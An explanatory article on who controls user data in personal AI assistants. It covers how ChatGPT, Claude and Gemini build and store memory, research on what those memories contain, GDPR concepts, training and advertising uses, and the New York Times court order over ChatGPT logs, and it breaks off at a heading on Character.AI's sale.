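# Privacy and data sovereignty in personal AI: who controls a user's data when assistants reason over it

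## What a personal assistant holds about its user, and what control means

A personal AI assistant is software that answers questions, drafts text and carries out tasks for one person in ordinary language, usually running on a company's servers. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. At first these programs kept nothing from one conversation to the next. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 post about the feature, ChatGPT gained a memory in April 2024 as a list of saved facts about each user. Other companies followed. Assistant memory is the information about a user that an assistant keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. Privacy disputes over these products are largely about that record and the mailboxes, calendars and files that feed it.

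Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a restaurant near Bologna for forty people the night before a sister's wedding. The user adds that the food should be mild because of an ulcer, and that there should be enough dishes without raw fish because a cousin is pregnant.

The company that runs the assistant now has a written record of the sister's plans and of one fact each about the user's and the cousin's health. If the user has linked a mailbox and a calendar, the assistant can also look up the exact date, the guest list and the last caterer's quote. Software can then infer things that nobody typed, such as the user's rough income or which relative organises the family.

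### Three kinds of data

People tell AI assistants a great deal about themselves. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated chat histories, found personal data in 35% of all conversations and 51% of those about health. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Both studies relied on volunteers, who may be less guarded than most users or have less to hide. The figures therefore can't be taken as rates for users in general, but they are too high to be explained by occasional slips.

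Connected services supply the second kind of data. A connector is a link that lets an assistant read or act in another service, such as email. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail among the feature's possible sources. *AI Agents and Memory*, from the think tank New America, gives the example of an assistant that books a doctor's appointment using a preference for mornings from the calendar, a usual means of transport from a navigation app and insurance details from a health app, without asking the user for any of them. The user wrote little of this material for the assistant, and other people wrote much of it, since most of an inbox is messages from others.

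Derived data are the conclusions a system draws about a person, as opposed to what the person told it. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, describe how a system first extracts facts from messages and then derives further attributes from those facts. In their example, a woman asks for help with a short email requesting sick leave. She has not mentioned her position at work, her relationship with her manager or the state of her health, yet a language model can plausibly infer all three from general knowledge of such emails.

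Such guesses are more accurate for some users than for others. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users stated their age, gender or similar facts, then had an openly available model guess those facts from the remaining messages. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. It misclassified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. The experiment measured what a model can extract when researchers ask it to, not what any company's assistant does by default. Still, it suggests that leaving out obvious facts may not protect users, and it shows that errors in a profile can be systematic.

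*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 users who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. For 96% of the entries, the researchers detected no request to save anything, though they searched for words such as "remember" and "store" and would have missed requests phrased differently. About 28% of entries contained personal data in the legal sense, and 52% described a state of mind, most often a desire or a goal. About three quarters stated or paraphrased something the user had written. Others inferred more than the user had written. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, the entry recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

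OpenAI says in its help page *Your Year with ChatGPT* that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of participants and concluded that practice departs from this policy. Their published percentages do not quite prove it. Health entries make up roughly 4% of the total, about the same share as entries that users explicitly requested, so in principle users could have requested all the health entries. But they would then have requested almost nothing else, which is hard to believe. A person who mentions an ulcer while looking for a restaurant should not assume that the assistant will not remember it.

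Researchers use the term interdependent privacy for cases in which one person's privacy depends on what another person shares, as with contact lists, group chats and shared calendars. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight open models notice the problem, using 97 short scenarios in which someone is about to share data that also concern other people. Six models recognised more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to several people. Seven scored below 74% when asked to identify the additional people affected, and five scored below 77% on whether sharing was appropriate. The correct answer to the question about appropriateness was always no, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly on it. The models were also already old in 2026. The useful finding is that they were better at noticing that other people were involved than at working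 out which ones.

### Six powers that make up control

Users who say they want control of this record may mean any of several things:

- to see it, which includes reading the conclusions as well as the facts;
- to correct it, for instance when the assistant has noted that the user is the one who is pregnant;
- to delete it, together with the copies behind it;
- to move it to another assistant;
- to refuse a use, so that the ulcer may guide restaurant searches but not advertising;
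- to exclude others, so that the provider's staff, its business partners or a thief cannot read it at all.

Products grant these powers separately, so a user who has one may not have the others. A ChatGPT user can open a summary of what the assistant remembers and type corrections into it, but OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details. The user can therefore correct only visible memory, the part that the product shows. In *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, Ruchika Joshi (2025) of the Center for Democracy and Technology reports an earlier example of this limit. When Joshi asked ChatGPT what it knew about Joshi's personal life, the answer did not fully match its list of saved memories.

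The same summary offers the option "Don't mention this again". Clicking it for the ulcer makes the assistant mention ulcers less often but does not delete the chat that contains the word. Similarly, disconnecting Gmail ends the assistant's access to the mailbox but leaves past conversations that already drew on it unchanged.

Moving a record to a new assistant does not remove it from the old one. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a tool Google released in March 2026 for bringing memories from other assistants into Gemini. The user pastes a prompt from Google into the old assistant, copies the resulting summary and adds it to Gemini. Unless the user also deletes the original, two companies now hold the record. A user can also keep others out of the data without being able to see it. A model that runs entirely on the user's own phone could block all outside access and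 still store notes that the user has no page to read.

Ordinary users draw some of these distinctions themselves. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chat histories, and asked them about 215 such inferences. Most were more curious than alarmed. They were broadly comfortable with the provider using the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using them. When an inference bothered them, some wanted it corrected or removed, while others accepted that it existed and wanted to decide who else could use it. The study is weak evidence of how many people hold each view, because the sample was small and the inferences came from the researchers' tool rather than OpenAI's own files, but it is decent evidence that a single on-off switch for memory would not satisfy these users.

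The cousin has no account and so cannot exercise any of the six through the product. The law instead starts with the person the data describe, no matter who typed the data.

### The vocabulary of the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It also covers companies outside the Union that offer goods or services, free or paid, to people in it, according to *CHAPTER I* of the text that Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, publishes.

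ISW Legal's *Article 4 — Definitions* summarizes personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. That covers the ulcer, the pregnancy and the wedding date. The wording doesn't require the information to be true or to come from the person, so a guess about an identifiable user's income is also personal data. Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that California's privacy statute expressly treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information.

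The controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A company that keeps a record of a user's ulcer so that its assistant can give better answers next year acts as a controller. A hosting firm that stores the record on that company's instructions acts as a processor. The same company can be a controller for some customers and a processor for others. If an employer buys the assistant for its staff and dictates what happens to their data, the employer acts as the controller and the assistant company as its processor. Users need to know which party is the controller because the controller has to answer their requests about their data.

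Two of the regulation's principles apply directly to assistants. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect data for specific, stated purposes and not to use them later for something incompatible. Data minimisation requires it to limit personal data to what the stated purpose needs. Knowing about the ulcer helps the assistant choose a restaurant, but whether the company may also use that information to select advertisements depends on purpose limitation. Under data minimisation, the question is whether the assistant needed to read the whole mailbox to find one date, or to remember the ulcer after the dinner.

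New America argues that assistants which act across many services strain both principles. They combine data as each task requires, so nobody can list the purposes beforehand, and they work better the more context they retain. This difficulty is greater when an assistant has a general instruction to be helpful than in the wedding request, where the purpose was clear from the first sentence.

### Two senses of data sovereignty

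People use the phrase data sovereignty in different senses, one of which concerns states. *Digital Sovereignty Strategies for Every Nation* (2023) defines a state's digital sovereignty as supreme authority over all its digital assets, including data, infrastructure, supply chains and knowledge. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) traces one early version of this sense to a 2010 Chinese government white paper on the internet, and to the idea that a country should have its residents' data processed within its borders.

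The other sense applies to individuals. In *Data sovereignty* (2021), Hummel, Braun and colleagues reviewed 341 publications and found claims to control by parties ranging from individuals to countries, with some lack of clarity about which was meant. The same group had argued in an earlier article, *Sovereignty and Data Sharing*, that sovereignty over data requires a controllable way to share them as well as privacy. That fits the wedding request well, because the user wants the assistant to know about the ulcer and wants a say in what happens to that information next.

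Data sovereignty here means a person's effective power over who holds, reads, uses, moves and deletes data about them. A government can control where data is stored without giving users any of this power. If it requires Italian users' chats to stay on servers in Italy, the company that runs those servers can still read about the ulcer as easily as before. Personal data sovereignty also doesn't mean that each user has sole control over a private file. As the cousin's case shows, one person's choices affect others, and for that reason *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) rejects reducing data sovereignty to individual control over isolated records.

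### What providers, regulators and advocates of user-held data want

OpenAI wants ChatGPT's memory to carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and constraints, and stay current over time. In one of its examples, a photographer asks what to buy for "my photography setup" and gets parts that fit their camera, because the model has a record of it. To meet these aims, the company has moved from saving facts on request to a background process that draws on many conversations at once. Users can review and correct the result on a summary page. Gaertner notes that companies advertise memory as a way of being known. OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information to improve its models, unless the user of a personal account turns that setting off.

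Regulators want companies to state their purposes, keep to them, and take account of people who never signed up. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead EU supervisor for several large technology companies. Its September 2026 review of five years of AI supervision, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has separate sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object and data minimisation. On 4 December, its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) addressed assistants that read private messages. The commission noted that people who write to a user are unlikely to know that an assistant has access to what they send. Several companies had planned to train models on such messages, but the commission obtained commitments that they will not. It also wants any training on health data to comply fully with the GDPR.

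Advocates of user-held data want to change where the record is kept. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) describes a personal data environment in which an individual gathers location history from Google Maps, purchases from Amazon and readings from wearable devices. It is private by default, so only that individual has access. *Towards a decentralized data privacy protocol for self-sovereignty in the digital world* (2024) argues that even good controls inside each product are not enough, because managing settings one service at a time is a burden. It says people should be able to set their preferences once, in a place they choose, for every service that uses their data. In the wedding example, the record of the ulcer would be in the user's own store, and the assistant would need to request access to it.

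## How an assistant turns conversations into a stored profile

In most assistants, the provider's software writes the record of the user, and the provider keeps it. The remark about the ulcer goes through several steps before it changes an answer, perhaps months later. *Mi-Memory* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026), a technical report on memory for assistants that work across phones, cars and homes, divides the process into observing, structuring, retrieving, assembling a context, answering and correcting. Information can be lost at any of these stages.

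### From a message to an entry

When the user sends the wedding request, the product first saves it in the chat history together with the reply. This history is already a form of memory, but a model can read only a fixed amount of text when it produces an answer, called its context window, and every extra word takes computing time. After a year of use, the history is too long to read before each reply, so the system has to pick out what seems worth keeping.

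ChatGPT's original design made that choice during the conversation. While writing a reply, the model could call a small program, "bio", which added a line to the user's list of saved memories. Dash and colleagues found these calls in the files that users download from OpenAI and traced each one to the message that triggered it. In the 1,058 conversations where ChatGPT saved anything, 2,050 of the users' 22,971 messages led to an entry, or about one in eleven. From the wedding request, the model might save "User has an ulcer and prefers mild food" but nothing about the forty guests. The entry doesn't show when or why the user mentioned the ulcer, or whether it has since healed.

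OpenAI identified two weaknesses in this method. The model needed strong cues before it saved anything, such as an instruction to remember a trip, and the saved facts became outdated. In the company's example, a user who is back home in California asks for take-out and gets a list of places in Singapore. To address these problems, OpenAI introduced the background process, which it calls dreaming, in April 2025 and rebuilt it in June 2026. Dreaming reads past chats, writes a combined account of the user and keeps it up to date, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". With this design, nobody can identify when the ulcer became an entry. It may appear as half a sentence in a paragraph about food, which the software may reword a week later.

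### Finding the remark again

Six months later the user asks where to take two elderly parents for lunch. The question has no word in common with the entry about the ulcer, so a plain keyword search would miss it. Many memory systems therefore also store an embedding of each entry, which is a list of numbers that represents the text so that software can find similar texts. The usual way to compare two lists, a and b, is

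similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). Suppose the lunch question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), the ulcer entry has (0.8, 0.6) and an entry about the user's camera has (0.8, −0.6). Each has length 1. The question scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 against the ulcer entry and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 against the camera entry, so the system retrieves the ulcer entry. A model computes real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

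Some systems don't use embeddings. The Darwin Agent Team also describes a lighter version of its system that keeps memory in plain text files and searches them with ordinary file tools. If the profile is short, the product can insert all of it into the model's context every time.

The product then copies what it has found into the context window next to the question, and the model uses both to suggest somewhere with a good plain risotto. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* uses the term for Claude's search of old conversations. OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks for personal context only when it is likely to improve the response. ChatGPT may also use such details to write better web searches, such as including a dietary preference in a search for restaurants, so the ulcer can affect the search query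 as well as the answer.

Assistants often fail to retrieve what they have stored. The Darwin Agent Team's main system scored 94% on one test of questions about long histories, 87% on another and 57% on a third. An assistant that doesn't mention a user's ulcer may still have a record of it, so users can't tell what an assistant has stored from what it mentions.

### Text outside the model and traces inside it

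This process does not change the model's weights, the numbers inside a trained model. Many users share the same weights, and the answers become personal because the product inserts different text for each user. If the product stops inserting the line about the ulcer, the model has no other source for it.

When a company trains a model on users' chats, by contrast, an algorithm adjusts a vast number of weights very slightly so that the model gets better at predicting similar text. Most single remarks leave no recognisable trace, but models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, especially ones that occurred many times.

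| Where the remark sits | Reading it | Changing it | Removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, saved entry or summary | Anyone with access can read it as ordinary text | The user or the software can rewrite an entry or summary | Deleting the text removes that copy |
| Embedding | The numbers mean nothing to a person, though software can sometimes reconstruct part of the text | The system computes a new embedding from the corrected text | Deleting the numbers removes that copy |
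| Model weights | Nobody can look it up, though the model may repeat it | No dependable method edits a single remark | Retraining without the remark removes it; unlearning, which tries to cancel the influence of particular data without full retraining, only approximates this |

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at the end of 2026

ChatGPT's current version of memory keeps a continually updated summary. The older version, which some users can switch back to, keeps a list of separate items. According to OpenAI, when a user turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, the company schedules what it learned from them for deletion within 30 days but keeps the chats themselves. Turning memory off altogether has the same effect, and if the user later turns it back on, ChatGPT may form new memories from the old chats. Temporary chats never add to memory, and the user decides at the start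 of each one whether ChatGPT may use existing memories in it.

Anthropic's Claude used to condense a user's chats into a summary every 24 hours. It now saves short files, one per topic, during the conversation, according to *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Memory is on by default for individual accounts. Users can view, edit, or delete each file, pause or wipe memory, or turn it off for a single chat before sending the first message.

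Claude leaves health information out of these files unless the user opts in, so it would not create one for the ulcer. But the conversation that mentions the ulcer remains in the chat history, which subscribers to paid plans can have Claude search. If the user asks in spring what they chose for the wedding dinner, the search can also return the mention of the ulcer.

Gemini combines standing instructions that the user writes with insights it generates from past chats. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as an example of an instruction. Google keeps these instructions until the user deletes them, but deletes the insights after 18 months unless the user picks a different period. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns that, with memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats, such as the ulcer, to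 personalise its answers.

Until November 2026, Gemini users could not check those insights on a single page. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reported on 10 November that Google was adding one, officially for adults in the United States with a Google AI plan, though it already worked in a browser on a free account abroad. The next day, *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) reported that the summary included home location, interests, health and preferences, drawn from connected apps as well as chats. Users can edit the summary directly or type an instruction to change it. Ellis had told Gemini about two cats and typed an instruction to remove them. Gemini could no longer say how many cats there were, but it still reported that Ellis had changed something about cats in the summary. This was a single test with a harmless fact, but if the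 same happened with the ulcer, a note that the user had removed something about an ulcer would reveal about as much as the original entry.

### Every copy of one remark

By the time the family has eaten the wedding dinner, the remark may exist in all of these places:

- the conversation, in the user's chat history;
- a saved entry or topic file, which OpenAI and Anthropic store separately, so that it stays when the user deletes the conversation;
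- a summary that the software compiled from this chat and others;
- embeddings of the conversation or the entry, if the product uses them;
- later conversations in which the assistant mentioned the ulcer or searched for mild food;
- logs, including records of deleted saved memories, which OpenAI may keep for up to 30 days;
- backups and other short-term copies, such as the ones Google keeps of temporary chats for 72 hours, partly in case a system fails;
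- conversations that human reviewers have read, which Google separates from the account and keeps for up to three years;
- a training set, if the user's settings allow it, and the weights of any model that the company trains on it;
- files that the user has exported or copied into another assistant.

Different actions remove different items, and users can't remove some items at all. When a user deletes a Gemini chat, Google tries to hide it immediately, then starts the longer process of deleting it from its systems. That process doesn't delete the reviewers' copies, because Google no longer links them to the account. Turning off Gemini's activity setting keeps future chats out of training, unless the user sends Google feedback, but it can't remove past chats from a model already trained on them.

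Users may be most likely to overlook the later conversations, because they arise from ordinary use. If the assistant writes "since you have an ulcer, I've left out the spicy places", that reply is a new record of the ulcer, which the software may use the next time it updates the profile. OpenAI therefore tells users to delete the chat where they shared or referenced the information, along with its other sources. Dash and colleagues found signs of this loop. New entries shared more words with a user's history when that history included the earlier entries, which suggests that old memories help shape new ones.

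Anyone who holds a user's chat history can also rebuild something close to the saved profile. Dash and colleagues asked openly available models to predict which memories ChatGPT would write from a given message. They trained one version on about 87 messages from five users and gave another just ten examples. When two of the researchers compared the predictions with ChatGPT's real entries, they rated about four in five as very similar. Deleting only the profile therefore does little to limit what someone with the chat history can learn about the user.

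### What ChatGPT saved, and how accurately

Dash and colleagues examined the memories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of use. Of the 80, 65 had saved memories. Only 84 entries followed a detectable request, and they came from 25 people. OpenAI's help article *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* has described saved memories as details that users "have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", which fits those 84 entries. The company's main help page is closer to the evidence, since it also mentions details that ChatGPT saves because they seem useful.

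GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each entry using the GDPR's definitions and found personal data in 28% of them. In 7% it found the kinds of data that the GDPR protects most strictly, such as data on health or religion, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry. These percentages are rough, because when two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time on average.

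Legally, the 28% is also probably far too low. GPT-4o judged each entry on its words alone, but every entry belongs to an account whose owner OpenAI can usually identify, so "User likes Nirvana" is information about that person just as a surname is.

The best-known accuracy figure, 84% from Dash and colleagues, measures shared vocabulary. On average, 84% of the words in a memory also occur somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. The overlap is 63% with the whole conversation up to that point and 47% with the single message that triggered the memory. Dash and colleagues say that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users wrote, but a memory can share most of its words with a chat and still misrepresent it.

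In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o compared each entry with the user's history and graded how well the history supported it. About three quarters of the entries stated or paraphrased something the user had written, 14% were reasonable inferences, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. The researchers graded 50 entries themselves, and their grades matched the model's about 94% of the time. Roughly 185 entries had weak or no support, an average of almost three for each of the 65 people. Some of these were probably correct. For example, one user attached a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved a name that the user had not typed, presumably from the file. GPT-4o did not have access to the file, so it marked the entry as unsupported.

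Saved memories can also include details the user never gave. One participant told ChatGPT to give somebody a more interesting occupation, apparently for a character in a story. The saved memory recorded that the person was now creative director of a sustainable fashion brand, a job the participant had never mentioned. The grading also checked entries only against the chats, not against the participants' lives, so if the user had invented the ulcer to get a milder menu, the entry about it would still have received full marks.

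### Health information in chats and in memory

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined health information in 179,057 conversations that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated in February 2026. Llama 3.3, an openly available model, sorted each conversation into one of seven kinds of health information, or none, and rated the privacy risk from 1 to 5.

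About 21% of the conversations contained health information, but most of these did not describe an illness. About 40% of them included an age, gender or occupation as background to a health or fitness question, and another quarter concerned habits such as diet, exercise and sleep. Symptoms made up 16%, and stigmatised conditions, such as mental illness or addiction, 8%. About 3.6% of all conversations received a rating of 4 or 5, which the researchers reserved for things like named clinics, patient numbers and stigmatised conditions. The share was 5.5% in Brazil and 3.2% in India and Pakistan. The model was told to assume that people who mentioned a symptom meant their own unless they said otherwise, so it may have attributed some children's symptoms to the parents asking about them.

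The researchers then looked at 7,051 memory entries from 766 of the same users and found no request behind 95% of them. Their search allowed for misspellings and included Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu phrases, which partly answers the objection that a simple word search misses requests. So two teams working with donors from different countries reached nearly the same figure. For the saved-memory design, it is safe to say that ChatGPT wrote almost all entries without being asked.

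Zaman and Hoque's figures for health information in memory are much less reliable. They report it in 41% of entries, but the same model gave 82% of entries a risk rating of 1, which on their scale means the text contains no personal health data. By those ratings, the share is at most 18%, so the two figures can't both be right. The 41% figure seems to come from counting entries that record only an age, gender or occupation, which make up 62% of the supposed health disclosures. Entries about symptoms or stigmatised conditions make up 3.7% of the total, close to the share of about 4% that Dash and colleagues found for entries with health data.

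Zaman and Hoque's data do not support their further argument that memory retains a disproportionate amount of high-risk detail. A rating of 4 or 5 went to 3.62% of conversations and 3.63% of memory entries. Symptoms made up 16% of the conversations with health information but 4% of the corresponding memory entries.

The researchers have stronger evidence about how ChatGPT records health details. In one example, which they reworded to protect the donor, a passing question about a cough became a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The cough may have lasted only a week, but the note records it as a trait of the user. Dreaming might correct a note about a trip, which has an end date, but an ulcer can heal without the user telling the assistant.

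Both studies examined the older list of saved memories, which researchers could count because OpenAI included the entries in users' data exports. By September 2026 OpenAI had made the summary the default, and as far as Zaman and Hoque can tell, the exports no longer contain memory entries. To study the version of memory that most ChatGPT users now have, researchers would have to work from the summary, which OpenAI says may leave things out. Zaman and Hoque also found no memory field in their own exports from Claude or Gemini, although Anthropic says that Claude's exports include all memory data.

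## Uses of the data beyond answering the user

When a user mentions an ulcer to an assistant, most copies of the remark exist because the assistant might need them to answer the user. Once a company holds these copies, it can also train models on them, use them to choose advertisements or let its staff read them. A court can demand them as evidence, and if the company fails, they can be sold to repay its creditors. Users have a setting for some of these uses, but others depend on a judge, whose decision the settings don't affect.

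### Training models on chats

The company sets the default for training, and the user can usually change it, as in ChatGPT and Gemini. But the company can change the default after a user has signed up. Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default until August 2025, when it announced that it would ask its users to choose. If a user agreed to training, it would keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days. Someone who had picked Claude for its earlier policy had to notice the change and respond to it.

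These settings were reasonable when the user had typed nearly everything in a chat, but connectors bring in other people's messages. The Data Protection Commission obtained commitments from several companies to drop their plans to train on such messages. It did so because it considers the practice a serious intrusion into the private space of "users and non-users" and a breach of the GDPR, as it explained in its statement of 4 December 2026.

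The commission's position on health data and other specially protected categories is less absolute, because a company may be able to meet the law's conditions for using them. Several companies have committed not to train on such data, and talks continue. The commission also reminded people of their right to opt out of training.

The timing helps, because the companies were still planning, and dropping a plan is far easier than removing messages from a trained model.

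### Correspondents who never agreed

Suppose a user connects a mailbox so that the assistant can find the last caterer's quote, and the search also finds a message from a cousin telling the family about a pregnancy. The user chose to connect the mailbox, can disconnect it, and can switch off training. The cousin made none of these choices and probably doesn't know that an assistant can read the message, and so probably can't object. Even a cousin who knew couldn't switch off training, because that setting is in the user's account.

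Anyone who sends a message takes the chance that the recipient will share it, but a relative who forwards an email has decided to share that particular email. An agent with access to a mailbox can go through years of messages from hundreds of people, and the user may never learn which ones it opened. The purpose can also differ. An assistant that reads a cousin's message to plan a safe dinner menu uses it much as the cousin would have wanted, but training a commercial model on the same message does not benefit the cousin or help with the dinner.

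The commitments the commission obtained only partly protect the cousin because they concern training. They don't stop an assistant from reading the message, quoting it in a chat or saving a note about the pregnancy in the user's memory. The commission says it will continue to assess other issues that agents raise. The commitments also seem to apply only to messages that a tool extracts from a mail or messaging service. In the original wedding request, the user typed the news of the pregnancy, so the ordinary training setting governs that sentence.

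Users also cannot find out whether the commitments cover their own assistant, because the Data Protection Commission named no company and published no terms. It obtained the commitments through supervision, which its September review describes as a voluntary process separate from formal inquiries. This let it act quickly, within weeks by its own account. But if a company broke its commitments, the commission would have to begin enforcement without an existing order to rely on. Its authority is also European, so someone in Boston has no comparable assurance.

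### Advertising

A company can earn money from a chat without giving the chat to an advertiser. The advertiser describes the customers it wants, and the company decides who sees the advertisement. "We don't sell your data" can therefore be true of a service that uses every chat to select advertisements.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would match advertisements to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to advertisements, and would give advertisers only overall figures such as views and clicks. It also said that advertisements would not influence answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. Users could turn off personalisation or pay for a plan without advertisements. Free users could also turn off advertisements by accepting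 fewer messages a day.

In October 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and advertisements they see across its services. Its example was a user who chats about hiking and later sees advertisements for hiking boots. Meta excluded subjects such as health, religion, sexual orientation and political views. Users could not turn off this use alone, so those who objected could only adjust their general advertising preferences or stop talking to the assistant. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, which suggests that privacy law there had more effect than any setting.

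At the end of 2025, Google said on its help pages that it did not use Gemini chats to show ads and promised to tell users if that changed. That December, Google advertising executive Dan Taylor denied a press report that Gemini would soon carry ads and wrote that Google had no current plans for them. Google could still change its plans, and it earns most of its revenue from advertising.

The wedding request shows that excluding sensitive subjects may make little commercial difference. A rule against using health data would keep the ulcer and the pregnancy out of the selection of advertisements, provided the software recognised them, but the family wedding, the party of forty and the region of Italy would still be enough for hotels, caterers and dress shops to target the user. Advertisers can also learn something from a click without seeing the chat. When a hotel pays to reach people planning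 weddings, it can assume that visitors who arrive through the advertisement are probably planning one.

### When staff read a chat

Companies have people read some conversations, mainly to check the quality of answers and to investigate abuse. Google has long advised Gemini users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see, but that advice is hard to follow in a product that works better the more information users give it. Users do not normally learn that someone has read a particular chat.

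Safety reviews can have greater consequences for the user. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it sends conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account and, if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, refer the case to the police. At the time, it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Most people would probably accept such a rule for threats of violence. Letting users opt out would defeat the purpose of the review, so they have to be protected by narrow criteria and trained reviewers, which outsiders can't easily inspect.

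These reviews may also produce new data about the user. Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, assigned risk scores to users it had flagged. The scores were later among the assets in its bankruptcy sale.

### The New York Times case

A court can require a company to keep chats or hand them over, whatever the user has chosen. The leading example is the copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI. They accuse the company of training ChatGPT on their articles without permission, and they wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence of what it reproduces.

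In May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, the order had no end date and included deleted and temporary chats. OpenAI objected that it would have to abandon long-standing privacy norms. Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, rejected the objection in June and suggested that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings. If a user deleted a chat about an ulcer that summer, it would have disappeared from their history, but OpenAI would have kept a copy.

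OpenAI said that its duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025 and that it had resumed deleting them within 30 days. It continued to hold chats saved between April and September, including ones users had already asked it to delete, in separate storage for use in the litigation.

Meanwhile, the dispute had moved to whether OpenAI had to hand over user logs. The publishers sought 20 million conversations, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The demand affected people with ordinary accounts, but not customers of ChatGPT's business and education versions or developers who use OpenAI's models through their own software.

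OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Judge Wang rejected this on 7 November 2025 and ordered the company to hand over the whole sample after removing identifying details. Law360 reported that she found OpenAI had not shown why removing those details, along with the existing confidentiality orders, would not protect its customers. She declined to reconsider in December because OpenAI had raised no new facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

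OpenAI had also appealed to Judge Stein in its memorandum of law of 24 November 2025. He upheld the order on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents". On an objection of this kind, a district judge overturns the earlier ruling only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. Stein's decision therefore means that Wang's balance was permissible, though he might have struck a different one himself.

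Removing names and addresses helps protect users' privacy, but Zaman and Garimella's experiment suggests that the remaining text can still reveal a good deal about its author. A guest at the wedding could recognise the family from a chat about a dinner for forty near Bologna, an ulcer and a pregnant cousin, though a lawyer in New York almost certainly could not. The court's confidentiality orders also restrict who may see the logs and what they may do with them, so the practical risk to any one user is probably small. But the users are not parties to the case, and nobody asked them. OpenAI made the privacy argument for them, although it also had its own reason to keep evidence from its opponents.

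The logs have since become evidence for both sides. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI offered that figure in its own defence in October 2026, and it excludes close paraphrases. The figure can support the view that the court exposed an enormous number of unrelated conversations to find a handful. It can also support the order, because the publishers could not have checked what OpenAI's search had missed if they had received only its results.

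The publishers also asked the court in July 2026 to penalise OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse the company of deleting ChatGPT logs, and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for the publishers' content. The complaint about deletion shows a conflict between two duties, because a company that promptly erases chats does what its users want but can destroy evidence once it has been sued.

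Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that, as of 2 November 2026, both sides were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, in which a judge decides issues without a trial. The ruling will concern copyright and won't reveal whether a particular user's chats were in the sample. No setting would have let users withdraw from it. Only chats that OpenAI no longer had, or had never stored, were entirely out of the court's reach.

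### The sale of Character.AI

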